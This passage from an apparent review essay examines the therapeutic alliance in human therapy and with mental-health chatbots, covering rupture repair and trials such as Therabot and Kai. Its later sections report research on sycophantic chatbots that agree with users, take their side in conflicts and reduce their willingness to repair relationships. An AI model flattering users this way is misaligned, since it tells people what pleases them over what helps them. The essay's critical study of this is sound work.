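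Flückiger and colleagues describe the result as an upward spiral, in which a better alliance reduces symptoms and milder symptoms improve the alliance. The spiral is weak by their own figures. Multiplying the two estimates shows that an alliance one standard deviation better than usual would reduce symptoms enough to raise the next alliance rating by about 0.01 standard deviations. The alliance also had a smaller effect for patients with more severe symptoms (roughly −0.04, against −0.09 for those with milder ones), which is discouraging if the bond is supposed to help the people who are worst off.

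Comparing patients with themselves does not control for causes that vary from week to week. Tom may have had good news about his job after the second session, felt more warmly towards everyone, and gone on feeling better. Most patients also improve as therapy goes on, and the alliance grows over the same period. The researchers' model has no term for time, so part of the association could reflect two unrelated trends. Patients made both ratings themselves, so a cheerful mood would affect both.

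A useful technique could also improve the alliance before it improves symptoms. Suppose Tom's therapist taught him something useful in the third session. He would then agree more strongly that they were working on the right things, and his alliance score would go up. Over the following week, he would use what he had learned and feel better. His alliance would have improved before his symptoms did, as the relationship view predicts, even though the technique caused both improvements.

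The evidence on timing is decent, and the within-patient comparison rules out many, but not all, third variables. There are still no experiments that change the alliance in psychotherapy, and the nearest substitute is the trial in which attentive acupuncturists got better results than businesslike ones. The alliance probably causes some improvement, but considerably less than one might infer from the correlation of .278.

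Chatbots could make it much easier to test experimentally whether the bond causes improvement. A developer can randomly assign users to a warmer or cooler version of the same program, whereas human therapists find it hard to change one part of their behaviour and keep the rest constant for twelve weeks. If users of the warmer version improved more, that would be direct evidence of a causal effect, at least for relationships with software.

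### The alliance over the internet

Internet treatment guided by a therapist falls between face-to-face therapy and a chatbot. For this kind of treatment, the 2018 meta-analysis found a correlation of .275 between alliance and outcome. Probst, Berger and Flückiger (2019), in *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders*, found .252 across 23 samples with 1,177 participants, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaiser and colleagues found .203. These differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval around .252 runs from .19 to .31 and includes both other figures.

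Probst and colleagues found that outcome correlated more strongly with agreement on the tasks of therapy (.28) than with the emotional bond (.16). In these treatments, whether a client thought the exercises made sense predicted her improvement better than whether she felt close to the person writing to her. This fits the view that techniques produce improvement, but it also fits the contextual model, which requires the client to accept the treatment as a way forward. It counts against the simpler idea that clients improve because they feel affection for the helper.

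*The therapeutic alliance in internet interventions*, a narrative review, found that clients gave high alliance ratings, roughly equal to those in face-to-face therapy, regardless of how much contact they had with a therapist. People may need very little contact to form an alliance. Or clients who like an online programme may express their approval of it when they fill in a questionnaire about their therapist.

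### How users rate chatbots

Researchers have now given the same kind of questionnaire to people who talk to software. They usually use a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which covers the bond, goals and tasks and is scored from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot users | Alliance overall | Bond only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wysa, 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression | 3.64 | 3.98 |
| Therabot, users in the randomised trial | 3.59 | not given |
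| Average in a 2026 review of reviews | 3.36 | 3.80 |

The Wysa figures come from *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022). The Therabot score comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), and the review is *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*. The Therabot researchers and the review both describe the scores as comparable to those that clients give human therapists. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) set out to make the same comparison for Woebot, using published figures for face-to-face and group CBT.

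There are reasons to discount these comparisons. Different people rated the chatbots and the therapists, and those who rated the chatbots had chosen to install an app or answer an advertisement for one. Wysa's users rated it within five days of installing it, and only 226 of the 1,205 rated it again three days later. The average was higher the second time, but people who dislike an app are unlikely to keep using it long enough to rate it again. Everyone who wrote the Woebot study worked for Woebot's maker, and Wysa employees helped write the Wysa study. Users' ratings also varied considerably. The standard deviation for Therabot was 1.27, which is large on a five-point scale and suggests that a substantial minority of users felt little alliance with it.

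The bond scores in the table are higher than the overall scores. If the three parts of the questionnaire count equally, the review's averages imply a score of about 3.1 for goals and tasks, compared with 3.8 for the bond. Chatbots therefore seem to do best on the part of the alliance that predicted outcomes least in internet treatment. We would expect this from software that is better at warmth than at working out what a particular person needs to do. Raters found the same weakness in the Aarhus chatbot.

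The Kai trial in Israel offers a fairer comparison because researchers randomly assigned distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy with psychologists, or a waiting list. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that students rated Kai as just as warm and professional as the group therapists. Group therapists have to divide their attention, so this doesn't show that Kai would match a therapist who saw each student alone. The lead researcher is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. Still, anxiety fell more in the Kai group than in group therapy, and if students found both equally warm, warmth can't explain the difference, which is a problem for the view that the bond causes improvement.

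Within the Kai group, users who perceived a stronger alliance improved more. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, report a standardised coefficient of −0.58 between alliance and symptoms, and one of 0.31 between alliance and engagement. The first is not directly comparable with the .278 from human therapy, because the statistical model and the definition of alliance both differ. In the plan they filed with ISRCTN, a clinical trial registry, the researchers defined alliance as how competent and empathic users thought Kai was. A student who is getting better has an obvious reason to call the program competent, so the coefficient is open to the same objection as the human correlation. The published analysis does not compare users with themselves from week to week.

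Outside trials, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people who reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot used it more often, but not for longer at a time. The direction of causation is again unclear, because a bond may bring people back or frequent use may make them fond of the chatbot.

### A questionnaire written for two people

A therapist and a client can disagree about goals. For example, the client may want to stop feeling guilty about her mother, while the therapist thinks they should first deal with her drinking. If they talk it through and settle on a plan, and she then reports on the questionnaire that they share the same goals, her answer reflects an agreement they reached together. The therapist can also fill in a version of the questionnaire, so researchers can check whether the two accounts match.

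Nobody can check a chatbot's side of the agreement in this way. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) describes a conversation in which Woebot tells the user that they can get through this together, and the only reply the user can tap is "Yeah". A user who later reports that she and Woebot agree on what to work on is right in a sense, but the script gave her no way to disagree. Generative chatbots allow any reply, but a sycophantic one will adopt whatever goal the user brings. She may then give it the top rating for agreement, even where a good therapist would have objected and received a lower one.

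The items about caring are even harder to interpret. Participants in the Therabot trial rated whether they felt that their provider cared about them, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). One user who agrees may believe that the program has feelings for her, another may mean that it behaves as a caring person would, and a third may be choosing the closest answer to a question that doesn't quite apply. All three would get the same score, although only the first is mistaken about what she is talking to.

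The philosophers Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel, whose work the 2023 paper discusses, place chatbots between tools and therapists. They argue that a chatbot is not a therapist because it is not a subject, but is more than a tool because people may experience and treat it as a subject. The alliance questionnaire measures that experience. It was not designed to test whether the other party is a subject, because human therapists always are.

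Interviews give less clear-cut results than the scores do. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, asked 26 adults to use Woebot and Wysa for four weeks and keep a diary. Eighteen described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the two, and eight described none. Whether a bond formed depended largely on how well the program fit the person. Some participants wanted to lead the conversation and disliked being steered, while others wanted the program to lead. They also cared whether its advice worked. Bonds formed among people with low well-being as well as those with high well-being, which matters because a bond that only the latter could form would have little clinical use.

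A score of 3.6 suggests that users find the chatbot pleasant and credible and feel understood. That may be enough for the contextual model's pathway through hope. However, the score is not evidence of a real relationship in Wampold's sense, which requires two parties who see each other accurately.

### The same words under two labels

Researchers can test whether people need emotional support to come from a person. They can show participants the same sympathetic reply and tell some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did. Any difference in how the two groups feel must then come from what they believe about who wrote it.

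In an early study by Yin and colleagues in 2024, participants described a difficult situation they were in and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, labelled, sometimes falsely, as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that these effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both when the labels were true.

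Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of believing that a reply came from a person. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply. Participants who believed that a person had written theirs found it more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions, than those who believed that an AI had. This difference persisted with longer and shorter replies and with several language models. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI rated the reply lower.

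The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about her, and less from replies that showed understanding. This is partial evidence on whether a client needs only to feel understood or needs someone who actually understands. People seem fairly willing to accept that a program understands their situation, but less willing to accept that it feels for them.

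*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found that people rated medical advice as more empathic when it was labelled as coming from a human, with an effect size of 0.27. This means the average piece of advice labelled as human was rated more empathic than about 61% of the advice labelled as AI. Advice attributed to a human working with AI did no better than advice attributed to AI alone, which suggests that therapists who disclose that a model drafted their messages may seem less empathic.

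Newer work suggests that the penalty may not occur in every setting. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which 641 and 500 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. The label made no significant difference to the ratings. GPT-4's texts scored higher than human texts for overall quality, recognising the friend's feelings and wanting to help (effect sizes of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.34 in the first experiment), but not for seeming to share those feelings.

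The disagreement with Rubin is smaller than it looks. In the first experiment, readers rated the quality of the AI's advice at an average of 4.13 out of 5 when they thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had. The gap of about 0.23 standard deviations is close to the 0.27 from the medical study, and it was not statistically significant partly because Festor and colleagues had set a stricter threshold than usual. They also excluded 288 of their 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly. And their participants were judging advice to somebody else, which makes it easier not to mind whether the author cares.

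Labels may matter more for what people choose than for how they feel afterwards. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labeled. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time in the first three studies but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from other writers whom raters had judged highly empathetic. People thus moderately prefer to be comforted by a person, although the average person is not very good at writing comforting replies.

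In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner. Students who thought their partner was human felt closer to it when it was actually an AI than when it was another student. Those who knew or believed that their partner was an AI still grew closer to it, but less so. They also wrote shorter answers, which the researchers interpreted as lower motivation to engage. This could be the most important label effect for therapy, because clients who engage less may not benefit as much.

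All of these experiments measured reactions to a few messages or a single conversation, not whether anyone's depression improved. Most participants were not in treatment, and Kleinert and colleagues excluded people who were. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so today's would probably write better replies, but those replies would still be labeled as coming from an AI. The trials of Therabot and Kai suggest that the penalty for this label does not stop people from forming what they would call an alliance, since users in those trials knew all along that they were talking to a program.

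### What users get, and what is missing

Chatbots are available at times when therapists aren't. People in the Therabot trial often started conversations themselves, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes a rise in use at times such as the middle of the night. Anat Shoshani, who led the Kai trial, suspects that constant availability is why Kai helped with anxiety, which tends to flare up before an exam or late in the evening. No human therapist could always be available, so research on human therapy provides little evidence of how much this helps.

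Another advantage of a chatbot is that it will respond to the ninth account of the same quarrel as attentively as to the first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* points out that human listeners get distracted, lose patience and burn out. Together with the experiments on labels, this difference makes it plausible that many users feel better understood by a chatbot than by the people they would otherwise have told.

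People may also tell a chatbot more. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on Therabot, thinks users were comfortable because a bot won't judge them, and Shoshani similarly points to reduced shame and less fear of burdening others. *Anna vs. Judith* suggests that a plainly artificial partner can itself encourage disclosure. Disclosure seems to help regardless of who is listening. *Third-party evaluators* describes an experiment in which people benefited from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether they believed their partner was a person or a program.

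The safety of confiding in a chatbot may have a drawback, though. A man who tells his therapist something he is ashamed of takes a risk, and if she doesn't recoil, he learns that another person can know this about him and still respect him. If he tells a chatbot, he takes no such risk and learns nothing about how people would react. It is unknown whether this difference affects recovery, but researchers could test this by checking whether users who confide in a chatbot go on to confide in people.

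A chatbot most obviously lacks a choice about whether to care. A friend who stays on the phone until midnight gives up sleep to do it, and you can see from this how much you mean to her. Wenger and colleagues found some evidence that perceived effort matters. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and the link was considerably stronger for human replies than for AI ones (1.00 against 0.59). Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers had, although it can produce such a reply in seconds. They may have judged effort by the length and care of the text, which works well for human authors.

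A chatbot also has no life to draw on. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI seems to have won people over by disclosing more about itself than the human partners did, but it was playing students with invented biographies. A chatbot that is honest about what it is can't say that it also lost its father at nineteen, so it couldn't win people over in this way.

Therapists also have professional duties that society can enforce. They must be trained, work to agreed standards, and conduct the relationship only for the client's benefit. Even if a chatbot is as kind as a therapist, no licensing board will hear a complaint about it. The 2023 paper observes that chatbot companies have become careful not to call their products therapy, while still inviting the comparison. Woebot's website, for example, called it a "personal mental health ally" and promised help without appointments or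 waiting rooms.

Finally, a therapist can ring a client who has missed a session, call a relative, or arrange a hospital bed. Therabot could show a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line, but the user had to press it. During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that a research team has to be ready to intervene, possibly right away. Users therefore gave the good alliance scores to a chatbot that had clinicians supervising it. A general assistant may give someone who wants to die an equally sensible reply and the same telephone number, but usually no clinician is monitoring the conversation and able to call her back.

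## Whether chatbots can notice and repair a strained relationship

Average alliance scores are little help in judging how a chatbot responds when its relationship with a user becomes strained. Such strains are common in human therapy, and many therapists consider repairing them part of the treatment. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, called it an open question whether AI systems can support this repair. Two studies from autumn 2026 have begun to test it.

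### Withdrawal and confrontation

Therapists call any strain or breakdown in the alliance a rupture, even when client and therapist are only vaguely aware of it. In a withdrawal rupture, the client pulls back from the therapist or the work, for example by giving short answers, changing the subject or agreeing with everything. In a confrontation rupture, the client opposes the therapist by complaining, rejecting suggestions or trying to take control of the session.

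In a withdrawal rupture, a client pulls away from the therapist or the treatment without openly objecting. Suppose the therapist of the woman who avoids the underground proposes that she ride one stop on Tuesday. She says that's fine. When he asks whether anything about it worries her, she says, "No, no, you're the expert." She then talks about her sister's kitchen for ten minutes, and on Tuesday she stays at home.

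In a confrontation rupture, a client might respond to an exercise her therapist proposes by saying, "You said that last week. I told you I couldn't, and you wrote it down again anyway." If he explains that the exercise helps most people, she might tell him that he isn't listening and that she doesn't know why she's paying for this.

In *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, Muran (2019) describes withdrawal as a client protecting the relationship at the expense of her own wishes, and confrontation as the reverse. Withdrawal is more common. Muran cites two studies in which observers found signs of withdrawal in every session they coded. They found signs of confrontation in 43% of sessions in one study and 91% in the other, which used a different coding system.

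Patients report far fewer ruptures than observers see. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) describes a study of 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42% of the sessions, while observers found signs of them in 77%, and there was no significant association between the patients' reports and the observers' findings.

Alliance questionnaires can miss withdrawal too. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who look for drops in alliance scores may overlook it. Muran asks whether such questionnaires partly measure compliance, because he and his colleagues found that patients who were friendly and submissive with others reported better early alliances. A client who tells her therapist that everything is fine may give the same answer on a form. Wysa and Therabot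 could therefore have received their scores of about 3.6 out of 5 even if users often withdrew silently.

### How therapists repair a rupture

Some repairs are quick. The therapist explains why he suggested the exercise, clears up a misunderstanding or offers a different task. Other repairs explore what the rupture meant to the client, which takes longer. With the woman who said "fine", a longer repair might go like this:

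1. The therapist notices that her answers have changed, and stops pressing the plan.
2. He describes what he has noticed and asks about it: "You went quiet when I mentioned Tuesday. What was happening for you?"
3. She says, after some hesitation, that he seemed to have decided already. He asks to hear more, although it is a criticism of him.
4. He admits his part in it, which is that he rushed her.
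5. She says that she wants to choose the day and the station herself, and they change the plan together.

In Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), experts rated attempts to change a client's behaviour or point out her patterns as less effective during a rupture than in later sessions.

A longer repair can also help a client understand problems in other relationships. Safran and his co-authors describe Liz, a 26-year-old woman with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. Her therapist told her he had noticed that he kept asking questions to keep their sessions running smoothly. She replied that he was in charge because he was the doctor. As they discussed this, she described how she worked out what men wanted, submitted to it and then resented it. She had been deferring to her therapist in a similar way, so the rupture let them examine the problem that had brought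 her to therapy as it occurred between them.

### Whether repair causes improvement

A later chapter with the same title, *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients whose ruptures were repaired did better than those whose ruptures were not. The correlation between repair and outcome was .29 (95% confidence interval .10 to .47), equivalent to an effect size of 0.62. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average patient with a repaired rupture did better than about 73% of those with an unrepaired one.

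If repair makes people better, teaching therapists to do it should help their clients. The chapter also includes a meta-analysis of six studies, with 276 trainees in total, that compared therapists trained in repair with other therapists. The correlation between training and client outcome was only .11, with a confidence interval from −.09 to .30, so it could easily be zero. The 2011 meta-analysis had found a much larger figure, .65, but that measured how much clients improved between the start and end of treatment, including improvement that had nothing to do with the training.

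Repair may not cause much improvement, which is one explanation for the gap between .29 and .11. Many studies identify a repair only from questionnaires, when the client's alliance score drops after one session and recovers over the next few. Clients rate the alliance lower when their symptoms are worse, so a bad fortnight followed by a good one can look like a rupture and a repair even if the therapist did nothing differently. A client's general ability to get on with people could also produce both the repair and the improvement, and *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* notes that not all studies control for such traits.

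But the training result is weaker evidence against repair than it looks. Suppose repair itself improves a client's outcome by 0.62, and training raises the share of ruptures that therapists repair from 40% to 60%. Then only one in five clients who have a rupture gets a repair she would otherwise have missed, so the average benefit for these clients is 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.12. The six studies found a benefit of 0.22, but they were too small to distinguish either figure from zero.

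Neither the correlation of .29 nor the training studies therefore settle whether repair helps patients recover. Training did change sessions in one study by Muran's group, where therapists became more affirming and less controlling, and their patients became more expressive and less deferential. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with therapists who treat depression, which may give a clearer answer. In the meantime, *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (Drug and Alcohol Findings, 2018) advises therapists to assume that repair helps, because wrongly assuming that it helps is safer than wrongly assuming that it doesn't.

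### Three models and 22 clinicians

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of chatbots and clinicians. The researchers wrote 21 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each about five turns long, based on the manual of a rating system for ruptures in human therapy. Fourteen contained one type of rupture and seven a mixture. The researchers gave seven conversations each to 22 mental health experts, five of whom were doctoral students in clinical programmes.

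For each conversation, the clinicians chose from six categories of rupture and then from 14 specific types. They also described how they would respond and rated replies from three models that had labelled the same ruptures: ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 Extended Thinking and Gemini 3 Thinking.

| Agreement with the researchers' labels | Models | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category (six options) | 100% for all three | 73.4% |
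| Specific type (14 options) | 90.5% to 100% | 55.8% |

The test seems to have measured knowledge of the manual at least as much as clinical skill, so it doesn't establish that the models are better than clinicians at noticing ruptures. The models' instructions contained the manual's definitions of all 14 types, and the researchers had adapted the conversations from the same manual. Clinicians who already knew the rating system at least moderately well chose the right category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others. Years of clinical experience made no significant difference.

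The researchers' labels are also debatable. In one conversation, all seven clinicians saw a user withdrawing into minimal responses, but the researchers had labeled the behavior defensiveness, a form of confrontation. All three models chose the researchers' category. The label may well be wrong, or the text may be too short to tell. One clinician noted that brief answers might be how a client normally talks.

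The study's most important limitation is that every conversation contained a rupture, and the models were told to identify which type it was. The study therefore didn't test two things a chatbot has to do in ordinary use: notice a rupture without being prompted, and avoid mistaking every short answer for one.

The models did less well at repair. The clinicians gave the models' replies an average of 2.99 out of 5 across 462 ratings. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88, but the overall difference between models was not statistically significant. Several clinicians considered the replies a reasonable first step that would not make the rupture worse. The clinicians' most common complaint was that the models moved to solutions too quickly, which the experts in the 2018 study also advised against. In one conversation, a clinician thought the user clearly wanted to explain the background,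 but the models kept pushing their own plan. Other clinicians objected that the models assumed what users felt instead of asking, or sounded scripted.

The models also used fewer strategies than the clinicians. Together, the clinicians used all ten strategies in the manual, while Claude used eight and ChatGPT and Gemini each used five. In 17 of the 21 conversations, ChatGPT either reassured the user that being defensive was understandable or invited her to talk about her thoughts and feelings. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 conversations.

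This part of the test was harder on the models than on the clinicians. Each model had to pick one strategy and reply in one sentence, which left little room to explore anything, while the clinicians could describe several strategies. A group of 22 people will also show more variety than one model. Nobody rated the clinicians' repairs, so we don't know whether a therapist would have scored higher than 2.99. The clinicians' comments show they knew they were judging AI, and knowing this often makes people rate a reply as less empathic. For these reasons, the study may understate the models' skill at repairing ruptures, though it probably overstates their skill at noticing them.

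### A simulated client who can take offence

Researchers can't tell from a single reply whether a repair works, because that depends on what the client does next. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates whole sessions using ALLY, in which a language model, GPT-6 Luna, plays both the client and the CBT counsellor.

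Each simulated client has a hidden alliance state (intact, slightly ruptured, seriously ruptured or under repair) and sensitivities that can trigger a rupture. One client, Marcus, is afraid of going to the cinema alone and expects people to judge him for having no company. If the counsellor keeps pressing for details after he hesitates, the alliance weakens and he becomes guarded. The same question does no harm if the counsellor explains why details would help and lets him decide how much to say.

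The counsellor never sees the hidden state or the sensitivities. Before each turn, a separate component checks the conversation for a rupture. If the rupture is slight, the counsellor adds one check-in, such as asking whether the activity suits the client. If it is serious, the counsellor pauses the CBT plan and follows steps much like a human therapist's: it comments on the change, explores what felt difficult, admits its own part and renegotiates the task. It then revises the rest of the plan. In Marcus's session, the counsellor remarked that his answers had become shorter, and he said he had felt pushed to come up with details. The counsellor later replaced a detailed account of his fear with a rough sketch.

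Across 228 simulated sessions, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 serious ruptures and 95 of 117 slight ones within two turns. It raised false alarms in 0.5% of the turns without a rupture. Two of the 59 serious ruptures were setbacks during a repair, and the counsellor resolved 55 of the other 57. Twenty licensed therapists rated a sample of 20 episodes and gave the counsellor's responses an average of 3.54 out of 5 for realism. That score can't be compared directly with the 2.99 in the study by Lee and colleagues, who asked about effectiveness.

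Chai and colleagues also removed the repair steps from some sessions. GPT-6 Luna, the same model that played the counsellor, rated the counselling 4.22 without these steps and 4.84 with them, on a scale from 0 to 6. This is evidence that repair raises a language model's rating of the counsellor's skill, but it doesn't show that a person would benefit.

The detection rates are high partly because the simulated clients express strain through behaviours the program assigns to them. Chai and colleagues warn that real clients may be subtler. Even with these clear signals, the counsellor missed almost a fifth of the slight ruptures. Text also leaves out some signals present in real conversations. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* found that longer pauses in speech marked withdrawal. A text chatbot can't hear these pauses, although its developer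 could record how long a user takes to reply.

The simulator's rules also determine when a repair has succeeded. For example, a serious rupture ends once someone has said what hurt, the counsellor has behaved differently from what the client feared, and at least two turns have passed without a new offence. The 55 resolved ruptures show that the counsellor can carry out the steps the program rewards, but not whether those steps help, because a simulated client has no depression to relieve. A real person might thank the counsellor politely and then stop using the app.

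ALLY is more useful as a design than as evidence. Its counsellor has a component dedicated to detecting strain, and Lee and colleagues recommend something similar. Ordinary chatbots could use the same approach, but developers would have to test it on real users before drawing conclusions from these percentages.

### What sycophancy does to a disagreement

Sycophancy could interfere with repairing both kinds of rupture. Suppose the woman who avoids the underground tells a chatbot that riding one stop is a stupid idea. A sycophantic model would apologise, agree and suggest a breathing exercise instead. This ends the conflict in one turn, and it is a good repair if riding one stop was the wrong exercise for her. But if she objected because she was frightened, the model has helped her avoid the train.

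She has also missed a chance to find out that a relationship can survive a disagreement. Muran describes a patient who angrily told her therapist that he did not care about what mattered to her, then feared he would reject her for saying so. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her, asked about her fear, and returned to her complaint. The patient learned that she could be angry with him without losing him. A user is unlikely to learn this from a chatbot that gives way immediately, because no disagreement lasts long enough to test the relationship.

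Withdrawal creates the opposite problem, because there is no visible conflict to respond to. The user and the model keep agreeing, so the transcript looks like good collaboration. Liz's therapist became suspicious because he was working so hard to keep things smooth. A model trained to please its users is unlikely to learn to treat a smooth conversation as a warning sign.

So far this is mostly theory, because the available studies have not measured whether chatbot users get better or worse at handling ruptures with the chatbot. But there is evidence about users' conflicts with other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

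The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic model. After eight rounds of conversation, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. A chatbot that avoids ruptures with its users may therefore make them less willing to repair their relationships with other people.

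In one experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with a neutral model. The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference from Cheng and colleagues' results. The neutral model took no side, whereas the alternative in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments told people that they were in the wrong. If so, removing the flattery may not be enough, and chatbots may also need to challenge people.

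The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Over three weeks, those with a model had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Here is how the sycophantic group compared with the neutral one:

| Outcome | Neutral model | Sycophantic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
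| How much more understood people felt by others than by the AI (points) | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions (out of 7) | 5.70 | 5.51 |

The drop in satisfaction was small (effect size 0.20), and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and its emotional well-being was no different. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic model expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (effect size 0.18). These results fit the worry that effortless agreement makes the ordinary difficulties of human relationships harder to accept, but three weeks is too short to know whether the effect grows.

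Users often want this agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of model without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. People can also notice the flattery. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, with a very large effect size of 2.32.

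Constant agreement itself strains the relationship for some users. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, quotes participants who disliked a chatbot for "pandering" or acting as a "yes man". Others appreciated having their feelings validated, often because they had no comparable support from people. This is a serious argument for some agreeableness, since someone whose family rejects her may need an affirming listener before she can benefit from being challenged.

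The clinicians in the study by Lee and colleagues were similarly divided over sycophancy. One said that it helps because people need validation, while others said that it prevents growth or makes the system seem not to listen. Several thought that agreement was useful at first but challenge was needed later. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that a model that cannot make that change is most dangerous for people with delusions. Such a model would also be a poor therapist for someone with an ordinary phobia.

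### Correcting a chatbot is easier than correcting a person

The best reply to these concerns is that users may not need to withdraw from a chatbot. Clients often hide their dissatisfaction because they fear offending the therapist or seeming difficult, but hardly anyone needs to worry about hurting a chatbot's feelings. A user can say that it has misunderstood, tell it not to give advice, or make it start again as often as she likes. Clearing up misunderstandings and changing the task are both recognised ways to repair a rupture, and a chatbot user can start either one herself.

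If this happens often, ruptures that clients would have hidden from a therapist may become open complaints, which are much easier for a model to detect. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) provides some indirect support. It reports that some users value ChatGPT as a space where nobody judges them, and people who don't feel judged have less reason to hide a complaint. For someone like Liz, saying no to a program could even be a low-risk way to start practicing saying no to people, though it is unknown whether such practice carries over.

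Users can easily correct a chatbot, but they can leave even more easily, since closing the app takes less effort than explaining what went wrong. Their corrections may also be unhelpful. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which users pushed AI systems to validate them. A model that follows every such request will become more comfortable to talk to but less able to help with anything the user is avoiding.

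How much a chatbot's ability to repair ruptures matters probably depends on the user. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose that working through ruptures is the main way therapy helps some patients, a useful addition for others, and unnecessary for the rest. They say this proposal still needs testing. If it is right, a user who wants help with a fear of trains may need only a chatbot that accepts corrections and keeps bringing her back to the exercise. People who habitually defer to others would need more than that, and they are the least likely to complain. To test whether chatbots can help them, a developer could randomly select some of the users who give a run of short or unusually agreeable replies and have the model ask them whether the conversation is really helping. The developer could then compare their symptoms with those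 of the users who were not asked.

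## What trials of therapy chatbots show

We need trials that measure symptoms to learn whether therapy chatbots relieve them, because a user's depression may not improve even if she finds the chatbot warm and clinicians approve of how it handles her complaints. Two such trials compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. They matter most here because the relationship view and the technique view predict different results for that comparison.

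The earliest trials tested scripted programs. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes one in which Woebot reduced depression more than a self-help e-book did after two weeks, with an effect size of 0.44. In another, four weeks of Woebot did about as well as a CBT group led by a clinician. These programs are now mainly of historical interest, but trials of them still supply much of the data in some meta-analyses.

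### Four studies of generative chatbots

For the Therabot trial, Heinz and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot sent its users daily prompts for four weeks, and they could continue using it for another four. Nearly all of them used it, for about six hours on average. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

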